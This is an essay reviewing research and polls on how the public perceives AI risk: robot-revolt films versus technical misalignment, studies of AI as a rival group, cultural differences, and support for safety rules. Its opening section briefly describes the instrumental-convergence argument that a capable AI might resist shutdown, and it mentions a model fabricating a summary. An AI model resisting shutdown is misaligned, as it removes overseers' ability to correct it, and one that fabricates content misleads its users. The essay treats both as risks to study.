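The typical machine revolt in films and the technical account of misalignment can end in the same disaster, but almost every step leading to it is different.

| Question | Typical film revolt | Technical account |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the AI cause harm? | It hates people or wants to be free | It pursues a target that people did not intend |
| What form does it take? | Often an armed robot | Any software, even a program that only writes text |
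| What goes wrong first? | The machine wakes up and rebels | Its makers set a poor target, or it learns the wrong one |
| What is the warning sign? | Hostility | Good scores earned in ways nobody wanted |
| What would help? | Destroying the machine | Better targets, testing, monitoring and the ability to correct it |

In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a capable system might also resist shutdown, without any anger or fear, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving its goals. A viewer who expects a powerful AI to fight its own shutdown could therefore be right, even if they wrongly attribute the resistance to emotion.

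The reason a fictional machine turns on its makers affects what people watch for in real ones. Someone who expects a dangerous machine to be hateful may feel safe with a friendly chatbot, although friendliness shows little about a system's goals. People who picture a robot may also overlook a program that has no body but can send messages, write software or move money.

The two accounts also lead to different expectations about timing. A film revolt usually begins with a sudden awakening, and until then the machines seem to work properly. On the technical account, small failures should appear early, in ordinary products, and become more dangerous as systems become more capable. An alignment researcher would therefore want to know what the model that made up a summary of a missing article would do with a harder task and more access, while someone waiting for an awakening would not be alarmed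 by it.

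## When AI is seen as a rival group

Psychologists have long studied how people react to groups they see as rivals, usually nationalities, immigrants or ethnic groups. In the past decade, some have asked whether people react to robots and AI in the same way. If so, fear of AI may come partly from a general distrust of outsiders, as well as from anything machines have done.

### How intergroup threat theory works

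Intergroup threat theory explains hostility between groups as a sequence that begins when people sort themselves and others into an ingroup ("us") and an outgroup ("them"). Not everything outside the ingroup counts as an outgroup. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, argue that people compare their own group only with groups that are similar and close to it. For example, people compare the University of California, Berkeley, football team with Stanford's, but not with Stanford's baseball team. By the same reasoning, software that writes and argues might be similar enough to people to count as a rival, while a hammer is not.

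People may then see the outgroup as a realistic threat, meaning a danger to the ingroup's safety, jobs or resources, or as an identity threat, meaning a danger to what makes the ingroup distinct or special. Psychologists also use the broader term "symbolic threat", which includes dangers to a group's values and beliefs. Later versions of the theory separate threats to the whole group from threats to individual members. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2022) applied such a version to medical AI in *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*

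| Kind of threat | To one person | To the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | An AI system leaks my medical data | AI takes health workers' jobs |
| Symbolic | An AI system overlooks what is unusual about me | AI undermines the country's health care system |

A sense of threat produces fear, anger or disgust, and these feelings lead people to avoid, resist or attack the outgroup. A patient can avoid an AI system by asking for a human doctor, and a taxpayer can resist robots by opposing public funding to build them.

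A realistic threat, one of the two main kinds, requires only that humans and machines compete for something. Identity threat, the other kind, can grow as the other group becomes more similar, because similarity makes the ingroup less distinct. People may therefore feel threatened by the blurring line between humans and machines, even if they never thought of the two as enemies.

### An android that outperforms people

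Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, tested whether human likeness makes robots threatening. They showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with one of two robots. One was Geminoid HI-2, an android whose hair, skin and clothing imitate those of its human engineer. The other was NAO, which has a humanlike shape but is easy to tell apart from a person.

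About half of the participants heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess. The rest heard only that the robots could do these things. The researchers then asked everyone about robots in general, using questions adapted from studies of ethnic and national groups. One statement about realistic threat was "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing". Another, about identity threat, was that advances in robotics "are threatening to human uniqueness".

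| Average rating | Android, outperforms humans | NAO, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | NAO, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.88 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 4.56 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1–10) | 5.12 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 5.21 |

The android made robots seem more threatening than NAO did, but only to people who heard that the robots outperformed humans. Hearing this did not raise either kind of threat on its own, although the researchers had expected it to. People who saw NAO felt about equally threatened whether or not they heard the comparison.

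The evidence on support for research is weaker. Among people who heard that the robots were superior, the difference between the android and NAO groups barely reached statistical significance. Among the others, the android group was slightly more supportive. People who saw robots as a realistic threat tended to support research less. The correlation was −0.45, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation for identity threat was −0.30.

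With only two robots, it is hard to be sure that human likeness made the difference, since one may have looked friendlier or more repulsive than the other. The results also don't apply directly to a chatbot, which can outperform people at writing without having a face.

### Robots that can disregard commands

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied how independent people believed robots to be. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. In one version, the robots were supposedly autonomous and could disregard human commands, while in the other they could only follow commands.

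People who watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat to human jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of this opposition, but the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger factor, which suggests that people worried more about practical harm than about human identity.

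This is the most direct evidence that picturing machines as independent of humans can reduce support for research. However, the description combined autonomy with disobedience. A robot vacuum cleaner that navigates a room by itself is autonomous in an everyday sense, but it still stops when its owner switches it off. The possibility that robots might ignore commands may have caused much of the reaction. If so, the result is closer to fear of losing control, but not necessarily to fear of misalignment, since a robot might also ignore a command in order to prevent an accident.

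Opposing robotics research is also different from opposing alignment research. The questions in the 2016 experiment were about a government robotics programme and taxpayer funding for robotics research. Someone who fears disobedient robots could oppose funding more capable ones and still want scientists to find ways to keep them correctable.

### A much smaller effect with an office assistant

Pauketat and colleagues tested a similar idea with Corion, the fictional assistant from their experiments on autonomy and feeling. In the first experiment, describing Corion as autonomous raised its average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, but agreement that AI in general may be harmful rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, whether Corion was described as autonomous accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived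 harm.

The effect may have been small because participants read about one assistant, Corion, and then judged all AI. They also read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. This may have made Corion seem more like a mistreated colleague than a rival.

People who read about an autonomous Corion also became more concerned about treating AI fairly and with respect. In the first experiment, their belief that AI deserves good treatment rose more than their belief that it may be harmful, relative to how much answers varied. Intergroup threat theory does not readily explain why the same description would increase both fear and moral concern. Autonomy may make a machine seem more like a person, capable of causing harm and of being mistreated.

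Describing Corion as autonomous did not detectably change support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that tested it. But people who saw more harm in AI were consistently more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. Both findings could hold even if believing AI is harmful increases support for bans, because the description raised that belief so little that any effect on support would have been hard to detect.

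Other studies also suggest that autonomy has limited effects. In *Robocalypse?*, 163 German university students did not have more conflicting thoughts and feelings about a robot when they read that it was highly autonomous. When people interacted with a real Pepper robot in a study by Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, its perceived autonomy affected how sincere it seemed but no other aspect of trust.

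### Patients who prefer a human doctor

People can avoid a machine without thinking of it as part of a rival group. Zhou and colleagues told 446 people that surgical robots were as accurate as human specialists, then asked how willing they would be to have an operation under one of three arrangements. On a five-point scale, average willingness was 4.47 for a human surgeon, 3.85 for a surgeon assisted by AI and 3.40 for AI operating on its own. Participants also felt more nervous, worried and afraid as AI's role grew. These feelings statistically accounted for 17 percent of the drop in willingness from the human surgeon to AI operating alone.

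In a second experiment, 330 people considered genetic screening, with health advice either from AI alone or from a doctor who used AI results. They were less willing to accept the advice from AI alone. Worry about privacy accounted for 27 percent of the difference, worry that AI would overlook a patient's individual condition for 12 percent, and concern about health workers' jobs for only 8 percent. A perceived threat to the national health care system accounted for no detectable share, although the experiment measured it roughly, with a single question.

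Threats to the individual patient therefore mattered more than threats to the group. Zhou and colleagues interpret the reluctance as a reaction to an outgroup, but they did not measure whether participants saw AI as one. The patients may simply have wanted their data protected and their unusual symptoms noticed, and they might have objected to a careless human clinic for the same reasons.

### More mind and more threat

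In national surveys reported by Anthis and colleagues, the share of Americans who agreed that AI may be harmful to them personally rose from 51 percent in 2021 to 59 percent in 2023. The share who agreed that it may harm people in the United States rose from 65 to 70 percent, and the share who agreed that it may harm future generations rose from 69 to 75 percent. Americans' ratings of AI's ability to think and feel also rose slightly over those two years.

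The two surveys don't establish that AI seems more threatening when people see a mind in it. They had different respondents, so comparing them can't show that those who saw more mind in AI became more worried. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and could by itself have raised both perceived mind and worry. The share who believed that some existing AI system is sentient, which was 19 percent in 2023, also did not change significantly.

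Attributing feelings to AI can also make people more protective of it. In the 2023 surveys, 56 percent agreed that AI systems deserve respect, and 71 percent agreed that sentient ones do. This difference suggests that seeing a mind in AI does more than make it look like a stronger enemy.

### A common rival

Rivalry with machines might also bring humans closer together. Jackson, Castelo and Gray have studied whether robot workers make differences between human groups seem less important. The idea is that people who usually see others in terms of nationality or religion may start to see everyone as simply human when a nonhuman competitor appears. According to Wang and Peng's summary of this research, more automation can reduce prejudice against other human groups because the threat to jobs makes people more aware of their shared humanity.

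Competition from machines may also divide people. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite research in which competition for scarce resources fuelled conflict between human groups and economic threat increased prejudice against groups seen as competent. A worker who loses a job to a robot may feel closer to humanity as a whole, or may resent the immigrants competing for the remaining jobs. The reaction probably depends on whether people blame the robot or each other.

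Wang and Peng suspected that a machine outgroup could strengthen human identity without threatening anyone. They developed a questionnaire about people's experience with AI and gave it to 806 Chinese adults. They also measured how strongly participants identified with "all humans everywhere" and with Chinese people, and subtracted the second score from the first. Participants with more AI experience identified more strongly with humankind relative to Chinese people. The researchers found the same relationship in a survey of 886 people half a year later, and among 981 people after accounting for education, international travel, gender, age and perceived threats from AI.

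The subtraction makes this result harder to interpret, because a person can get a higher score by identifying more with humanity or by identifying less with China. The studies were also correlational, so people with a more global outlook may have been more interested in AI to begin with. Wang and Peng accounted for education and travel, but these don't fully capture such an outlook.

Wang and Peng explain this by proposing that people who know AI well are more likely to see it as humanlike and close to human ability, and therefore as an outgroup. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that daily users of generative AI are the most likely to call it just another technology. Both could be right, since the surveys took place in different countries and the Chinese one was earlier. But Wang and Peng did not measure whether participants saw AI as an outgroup. They inferred it from how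 humanlike AI seemed to participants and how soon participants expected it to match people at most jobs.

### A human name and a humanlike face

If machines resemble an outgroup, making them seem more human might help people accept them or make them seem more threatening. Yan tested this in six studies with 1,128 Chinese participants (*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, 2026). Fairly small differences in what participants read or saw changed the results.

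In one study, participants read about an AI system that would help evaluate employees, described either as an algorithm or as a human resource assistant that had a human name and spoke in the first person. The humanlike version seemed warmer, but people were no more willing to work with it. In a similar study about general teamwork, people were more willing to work with an "intelligent collaboration partner" named Archie than with a "collaboration tool" labelled HAP (an average of 4.37 versus 3.92 on a seven-point scale).

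Participants were also more willing to work with AI when they imagined a very humanlike partner. But in two of these studies, the instructions also described the humanlike partner as more emotional, adaptable and capable, so people may have preferred it because it sounded like a better colleague.

Pictures had a different effect. Participants who saw a more humanlike robot judged it less competent (3.70, compared with 4.16 for a more machinelike one) and were no more willing to work with it. Those who felt that robots threaten human uniqueness welcomed the humanlike robots less than the machinelike ones. This fits the idea of identity threat, but participants answered the questions about uniqueness last, so an unpleasant picture may have increased their concern about uniqueness rather than the other way around.

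Yan also had one sample read an article that made AI seem a greater threat to jobs and resources, and another sample read a less threatening one. Yan expected that people who read the more threatening article would no longer prefer a humanlike partner, but they still did. Because the articles went to separate samples with different questionnaires, the comparison can't establish what effect the threat had. The surviving records also lack some of the instructions and the reasons for excluding 101 people. These results aren't enough to support a general claim that humanlike AI is more threatening or more welcome.

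### Whose interests the AI serves

Most of these studies, like most polls, did not ask about an AI's goals. *Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the subject of conflicting goals by asking whether "the interests of AI and humans are aligned" and how far AI can operate without human help.

In a survey of 300 Americans, those who thought AI was more autonomous were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about it, with a correlation of 0.32. Those who thought its interests matched people's were less likely to believe them (−0.19). Beliefs about AI's intelligence were not significantly related to belief in the conspiracy theories. Similarly, in the 2016 robot experiment, superior ability alone did not make robots threatening.

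The researchers then ran three experiments with fictional AI systems, including ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, and ChatBanker, a bank's chatbot. Participants read that the system either did or did not need input from users, and that it served either the users' interests or those of the company behind it. They then rated their agreement with conspiracy theories about the system from 1 to 7.

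| Experiment | Needs users' input | Works without it | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

Both autonomy and conflicting interests increased suspicion in every experiment, although average ratings stayed below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned toward disagreeing. Perceived threat to society seemed to explain part of the increase, but in each of the first two experiments it did so for only one of the two features, and the feature was different in each. The autonomy descriptions also suggested that the system might be invading users' privacy, because it knew what they wanted without being asked, and that can arouse suspicion by itself.

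Half of the conspiracy theories in the original questionnaire were about people misusing AI, such as governments and companies using it to monitor citizens. The other half were about AI itself acting against people, such as by collecting information to control humanity. Zhao and colleagues combined the two halves because answers to them were closely correlated (0.78). This makes statistical sense, but it mixes fear of misuse with fear of misalignment. Calling every item a conspiracy theory is also questionable, since companies do use AI to track people.

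In every version, ShopWise did what its developers wanted. To measure fear of misalignment, researchers would need to add a version in which it did not. For example, it might learn to recommend products that customers buy and then return, which raises its sales score but costs customers and the company money. If people found this version more threatening than the one that serves the company, they would be reacting to the AI's own aims and not just to a business that puts profit first.

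## Whether the divide is the same across cultures

Most experiments on machines as rivals took place in the United States or China, so their results may not hold elsewhere. Many writers claim that people in Western countries see intelligent machines as rivals, while people in East Asia see them as companions. If so, fear of AI turning on people should be weaker where fewer people see humans and machines as opposing sides.

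The usual illustration of cultural differences is a pair of fictional robots. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of research on AI's social effects, contrasts the killer robots of the *Terminator* films with Mighty Atom, or Astro Boy, a beloved Japanese manga character. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) opens with the 2015 Japanese film *Sayonara*, in which a robot reads poems to an abandoned young woman dying after a nuclear disaster. A real android, Geminoid F, played the part, and American audiences were astonished to see robots so full of affection.

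But a few famous characters can't represent whole regions. The story of the robot revolt came into English from a Czech play. Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* covers many more places. According to CFI, the research centre Cave directs, each of the book's 25 chapters examines how one region or culture imagines intelligent machines, using sources from ancient philosophy to science fiction and policy documents. DeepMind, an AI company, helped fund the four-year project that led to the book.

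Friendlier pictures of machines also exist outside East Asia. Ge and colleagues point to Cree, Lakota and Hawaiian traditions that celebrate people's connection with all living beings and things. One group of scholars has drawn on such traditions to propose that people "make kin" with AI. But the Budapest interviews showed that people can know a story without believing it.

### Spirits in made things

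Techno-animism is the view that man-made things, including machines, can have a spirit. Some scholars use it to explain why Japanese people seemed to accept Sony's robot dog AIBO and Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO so easily. They trace the attitude to Shinto, a Japanese religion that recognises spirits in all beings.

Naho Kitano made a well-known version of this argument, which Connor Wright summarises in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Kitano holds that natural and technological things have souls that intertwine with human ones. Wright also mentions a more ordinary reason for confidence, that people in Japan assume designers will make robots respect society's values. People who assume this have little reason to fear misalignment, whether or not they believe objects have souls.

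Techno-animism, the belief that machines have spirits, might increase fear of AI in some people and reduce it in others. A spirit can be hostile, and a machine with a will of its own can refuse to help. In the experiments with the office assistant Corion, autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful.

There is little survey evidence on whether techno-animists expect AI to be friendlier. Pauketat and colleagues measured techno-animism in two of their Corion experiments by averaging people's agreement with three statements, including that the spirits of humans, natural entities and AI systems "can interact with each other". But they included the scale to account for differences between participants while testing the effects of autonomy and feeling, not to answer this question. A study of the question would have to ask people in several countries about both spirits and misalignment, then check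 whether believers were less afraid than others in their own country.

A Japanese family can enjoy a robot dog and still not want a robot to care for an elderly relative. *Global AI Ethics* cites ethnographers who found that most families were rather unwilling to use robots for such care and preferred the human touch.

### Controlling AI or connecting with it

Ge and colleagues tested an explanation that doesn't depend on religion. Psychologists distinguish an independent model of the self, in which people see themselves as separate individuals acting on their surroundings, from an interdependent model, in which they see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. Earlier research had found that the independent model was more common among European Americans and the interdependent model among Chinese people, while African Americans showed a mixture of the two.

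A pilot study with 373 people tested whether this pattern extended to the environment in general. Participants chose which of seven pictures showed their ideal relationship between a person and the environment. The pictures used arrows to represent influence, from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). The average was 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

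The main study surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people online. Each participant read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, including ones that manage a home, help people learn and monitor endangered species. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), they then separately rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected with it.

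European Americans rated control 4.21 on average and connection 2.61. Chinese participants rated the two almost equally, at 3.72 and 3.81. African Americans were close to European Americans on control (4.08) and between the other two groups on connection (3.13).

The groups differed much more over connection than over control, with cultural group accounting for 17 percent of the variation in how people rated connection but only 5 percent for control. Chinese participants still considered control important. Across the whole sample, people who valued control more tended to value connection less, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.24), so valuing one does not rule out valuing the other.

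Participants also made nine choices between two descriptions of their ideal AI. The differences here were larger.

| Ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Interacts with people on terms made by AI | 20% | 20% | 52% |

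The last row is the most surprising because an AI that sets the terms sounds frightening, but participants were describing an ideal AI, which would presumably be benevolent. Someone might love to have a considerate, independent AI at home and still worry that real companies will build a dangerous one. The study measured what people want, which is only indirect evidence of what they expect or fear.

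The samples were also small and differed in more than culture. The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans (32 on average, compared with 40), and more of them were men (70 percent, compared with 46 percent). They also placed higher on their country's income scale. The differences between groups remained after Ge and colleagues accounted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but the researchers acknowledge that other factors could explain them. They did not measure fear of being replaced at work, for example.

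The African American results give reason to doubt that there is a single Western attitude. Nearly half of this group wanted an AI with autonomy, although they live in the same country as the European Americans and rated themselves at least as familiar with AI.

### East Asia is not one public

Japan does not stand out from Europe in opinion polls on general feelings about AI, though it should if East Asians generally saw AI as a companion. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people in 25 countries answered Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement.

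| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Responses in Japan and Germany are almost identical. South Koreans are the least likely of the 25 publics surveyed to be mainly concerned about AI, but they are no more likely than Swedes to be mainly excited. India's low level of concern is harder to interpret because about a quarter of Indian respondents gave no answer.

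The companion story has more support when surveys ask about particular machines. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyses a 2024 survey of 29 countries that asked about driverless cars, robot surgery and job losses to AI. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with the cars and the surgery than people in other countries. People in the Philippines, also in Asia, were the most concerned on all three questions.

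Willingness to ride in a driverless car is weak evidence that people see machines as companions, though. A passenger may trust the car's engineers or the authorities that approved it. The same results could come from respect for machines as reliable tools, which is almost the opposite of believing they have spirits.

The polling company Ipsos (2026) found further differences within Asia. In China, 83 percent of people were excited about AI, and in South Korea 74 percent were, while people in Japan reported relatively low levels of both excitement and nervousness. But only 14 percent of South Koreans thought AI would improve the wider job market, and 55 percent thought it would make it worse.

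### Optimism does not rule out worry

Excitement and nervousness can also both be high in the same country. In the Ipsos survey, 79 percent of Indians were excited about AI and 63 percent were nervous. In Australia, 36 percent were excited and 67 percent were nervous. The two countries are 43 points apart on excitement but only four points apart on nervousness, so a poll that reported only excitement would make their worries seem far more different than they are.

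Even so, the largest recent surveys find more worry in rich Western countries. Gallup and Microsoft polled 37 countries for a study published in September 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes more optimism than concern overall but high levels of worry in the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

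*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) quotes Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, as saying that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, but Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from Germany or France. "Uniquely Western" is also too strong for the other polls, given how concerned Brazilians were in Pew's survey and Filipinos were in the 29-country one.

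A June 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries came closer than any of these figures to isolating the fear of losing control. It was run by Public First, the firm behind *Politico*'s extinction poll. GZERO Media (2026) reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with lost jobs and misuse, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while those in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most optimistic.

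GZERO Media reports the fears for all 15 countries together, so it is unclear whether optimistic Nigerians are less afraid of losing control than pessimistic Canadians. The Nigerians may be equally afraid but expect larger benefits. They might also be thinking about jobs and economic growth, and hardly about control, when they say AI will improve society.

Brazil's ranking varies widely with the survey question. The country is among the most optimistic when people judge AI's effect on society, but among the most concerned when they choose between concern and excitement about AI in daily life. Opinion may have changed in the year between the surveys, but a fixed national attitude toward machines would not easily explain both results.

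### Income, trust and experience

Countries differ in wealth as well as culture. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a newer Pew survey of 37 countries, concern was especially widespread in high-income ones. People in high-income countries were also more likely than those in middle-income ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). One plausible reason is that AI threatens office jobs, which are more common in rich countries, while people in poorer countries hope it will bring growth and opportunity.

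Income could therefore explain much of the apparent contrast between the United States and India, even if people in both countries think of machines the same way. But it can't explain everything, because Japan and South Korea are rich but less concerned than the United States, while Brazil is much poorer and about equally concerned.

Trust in institutions may account for some of the rest. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks. Poushter and colleagues found that people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Morning Consult (2025) similarly found that fear of AI was lower where people trusted technology companies more. China and the United States were at opposite ends of its scale of fear.

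Trust in a regulator is separate from cultural beliefs about machines, and it can differ sharply within one country. Fifty-four percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. People who already like AI may be more willing to believe that somebody can manage it, so trust could result from optimism as well as cause it.

Gallup found that frequent users of AI worry less about it and trust its answers more, but people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Pew's data have a similar pattern. People in richer countries have heard much more about AI (a correlation of 0.81 with income per person), but within many countries, those who have heard a lot are more likely to be excited. In Greece, 20 percent of people who are online almost constantly were mainly concerned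 about AI, compared with 52 percent of those online less often (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*).

The countries that use AI most are not the least worried, so something else about them must be raising worry, such as their job markets, their news or their distrust of technology companies. Diego-Rosell adds that general stress may affect answers about AI, which could apply to Egypt and Palestine, and that the survey can't show whether using AI reduces worry or calmer people use it more.

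Changes over time are another reason not to attribute every national difference to culture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos surveys to show that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 9 in China. Ideas about the self or about spirits in objects are unlikely to have changed that quickly. They could still influence a country's initial opinion of AI, which products and news then change.

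Bautista and colleagues provide a rough upper limit for the role of culture. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in people's answers about jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery, and the rest was among people in the same country. The 5 to 7 percent includes the effects of income, government and everything else that differs between countries, as well as national culture. The limit is approximate because careless answers inflate the differences among individuals, and answers about machines with their own goals might differ more between countries.

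Researchers have seldom made the comparisons needed to settle whether the divide is the same across cultures. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes toward AI and found that only about one in ten compared several countries. Twenty-eight percent of the studies covered the United States and 6 percent covered Japan. Researchers could test the question better by asking people in countries with similar incomes, such as Germany and Japan, the same question about AI pursuing unintended aims, and by recording each person's job, trust in government, use of AI and beliefs about machines.

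## From worry to support for rules and safety research

Large majorities of Americans want safety rules for AI, even when pollsters mention that the rules could slow development or help China take the lead. People who see more risk in AI are more likely to support restrictions. But it is unclear how much of this support comes from fear of misalignment, because most studies combine that fear with others or leave it out. Researchers know even less about public support for alignment research, which the main polls on AI rules don't cover.

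### What Americans want done

In September 2026, 86 percent of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Quinnipiac University Poll ran the survey with the university's schools of computing and business. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said companies should slow down. The option to stop didn't specify how long an evaluation would take, so people who chose it may have had in mind a few months of testing or a pause of decades.

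The Associated Press and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults that month. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults considered keeping AI under human control a high priority for the government, with little difference between the parties.

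"Human control" of AI has an everyday meaning as well as the one alignment researchers use. Rutgers University found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Someone who wants AI under human control may therefore be thinking of a loan officer who can overrule a computer rather than a system that resists shutdown.

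The AI Policy Institute, which researches and polls on advanced AI, asked more specific questions for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online volunteer panels on June 10–11 and had them choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
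| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |

Support for banning more powerful AI systems until research proves them safe dropped from 63 to 21 percent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most people who accept a ban seem to want some protection and will take a milder form if one is available.

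The institute's highest figures came from statements that people were asked to agree or disagree with. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People tend to agree with survey statements, but that tendency could hardly produce majorities this large by itself. A bigger problem is that respondents weren't told what an off switch would cost or how it would work, so they had little reason to object.

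Another statement combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Eighty-four percent agreed. A person who doubts the risk but wants Congress to look into it has no good way to respond.

The report's title sounds like advocacy, but the institute published its full question wording and tried several versions. Majorities supported federal oversight in all eight versions, though the level varied with the question, from 59 percent for national security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards over no regulation.

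Organisations with different interests have found similar majorities. Bryson Gillette surveyed adults for the Future of Life Institute, which favours a pause in AI development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both, although development can't be paused and continue slowly at the same time. These answers probably express a general wish for caution more than a choice between two plans.

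Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American competitiveness in technology, worked together on the survey. Because the question combined safety with data security, someone worried only about stolen passwords could also have chosen the rules.

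### Risk and trust as predictors of support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared worry with support for rules among 1,099 Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey.

The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging respondents' agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may be harmful to them personally, to people in the United States and to future generations. They measured support for slowing AI with three statements about public campaigns and government regulation. Three more statements measured support for bans on AI that is smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train such AI, and on the development of sentient AI.

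The researchers then estimated how well risk and three kinds of trust each predicted support, after accounting for the others and for characteristics such as age, gender, income and politics.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

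These are standardised coefficients, which put all the measures on a common scale. Among people with the same background and levels of trust, the model predicts that someone who scores 1.6 points higher on the seven-point risk scale, a fairly typical difference, will score about three-quarters of a point higher on support for slowing AI and about one point higher on support for bans. The coefficient for trust in companies, 0.05, is too small to distinguish from zero.

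Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support. Background characteristics alone explained 6 to 8 percent of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to 20 to 28 percent, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46 percent for both kinds of policy.

Trust in the government on AI had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (−0.05) or banning it (−0.01). People who trust the government on AI also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust companies tend to support rules less. But among people with the same level of trust in companies and the same level of trust in AI, those who trust the government more also support rules more. This makes sense, because someone who distrusts companies still needs to believe that officials can do better before supporting rules.

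The study is less informative about misalignment. None of its four risk statements mentions an AI system's own goals, and someone who fears only scams and lost jobs could agree with three of them. Respondents agreed least with the statement about extinction, which averaged 3.86 out of 7, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations. If the 71 percent who supported slowing AI and the 47.9 percent who expected extinction are both shares of all respondents, at least 23 percent wanted to slow AI without agreeing that it is likely to wipe out humanity.

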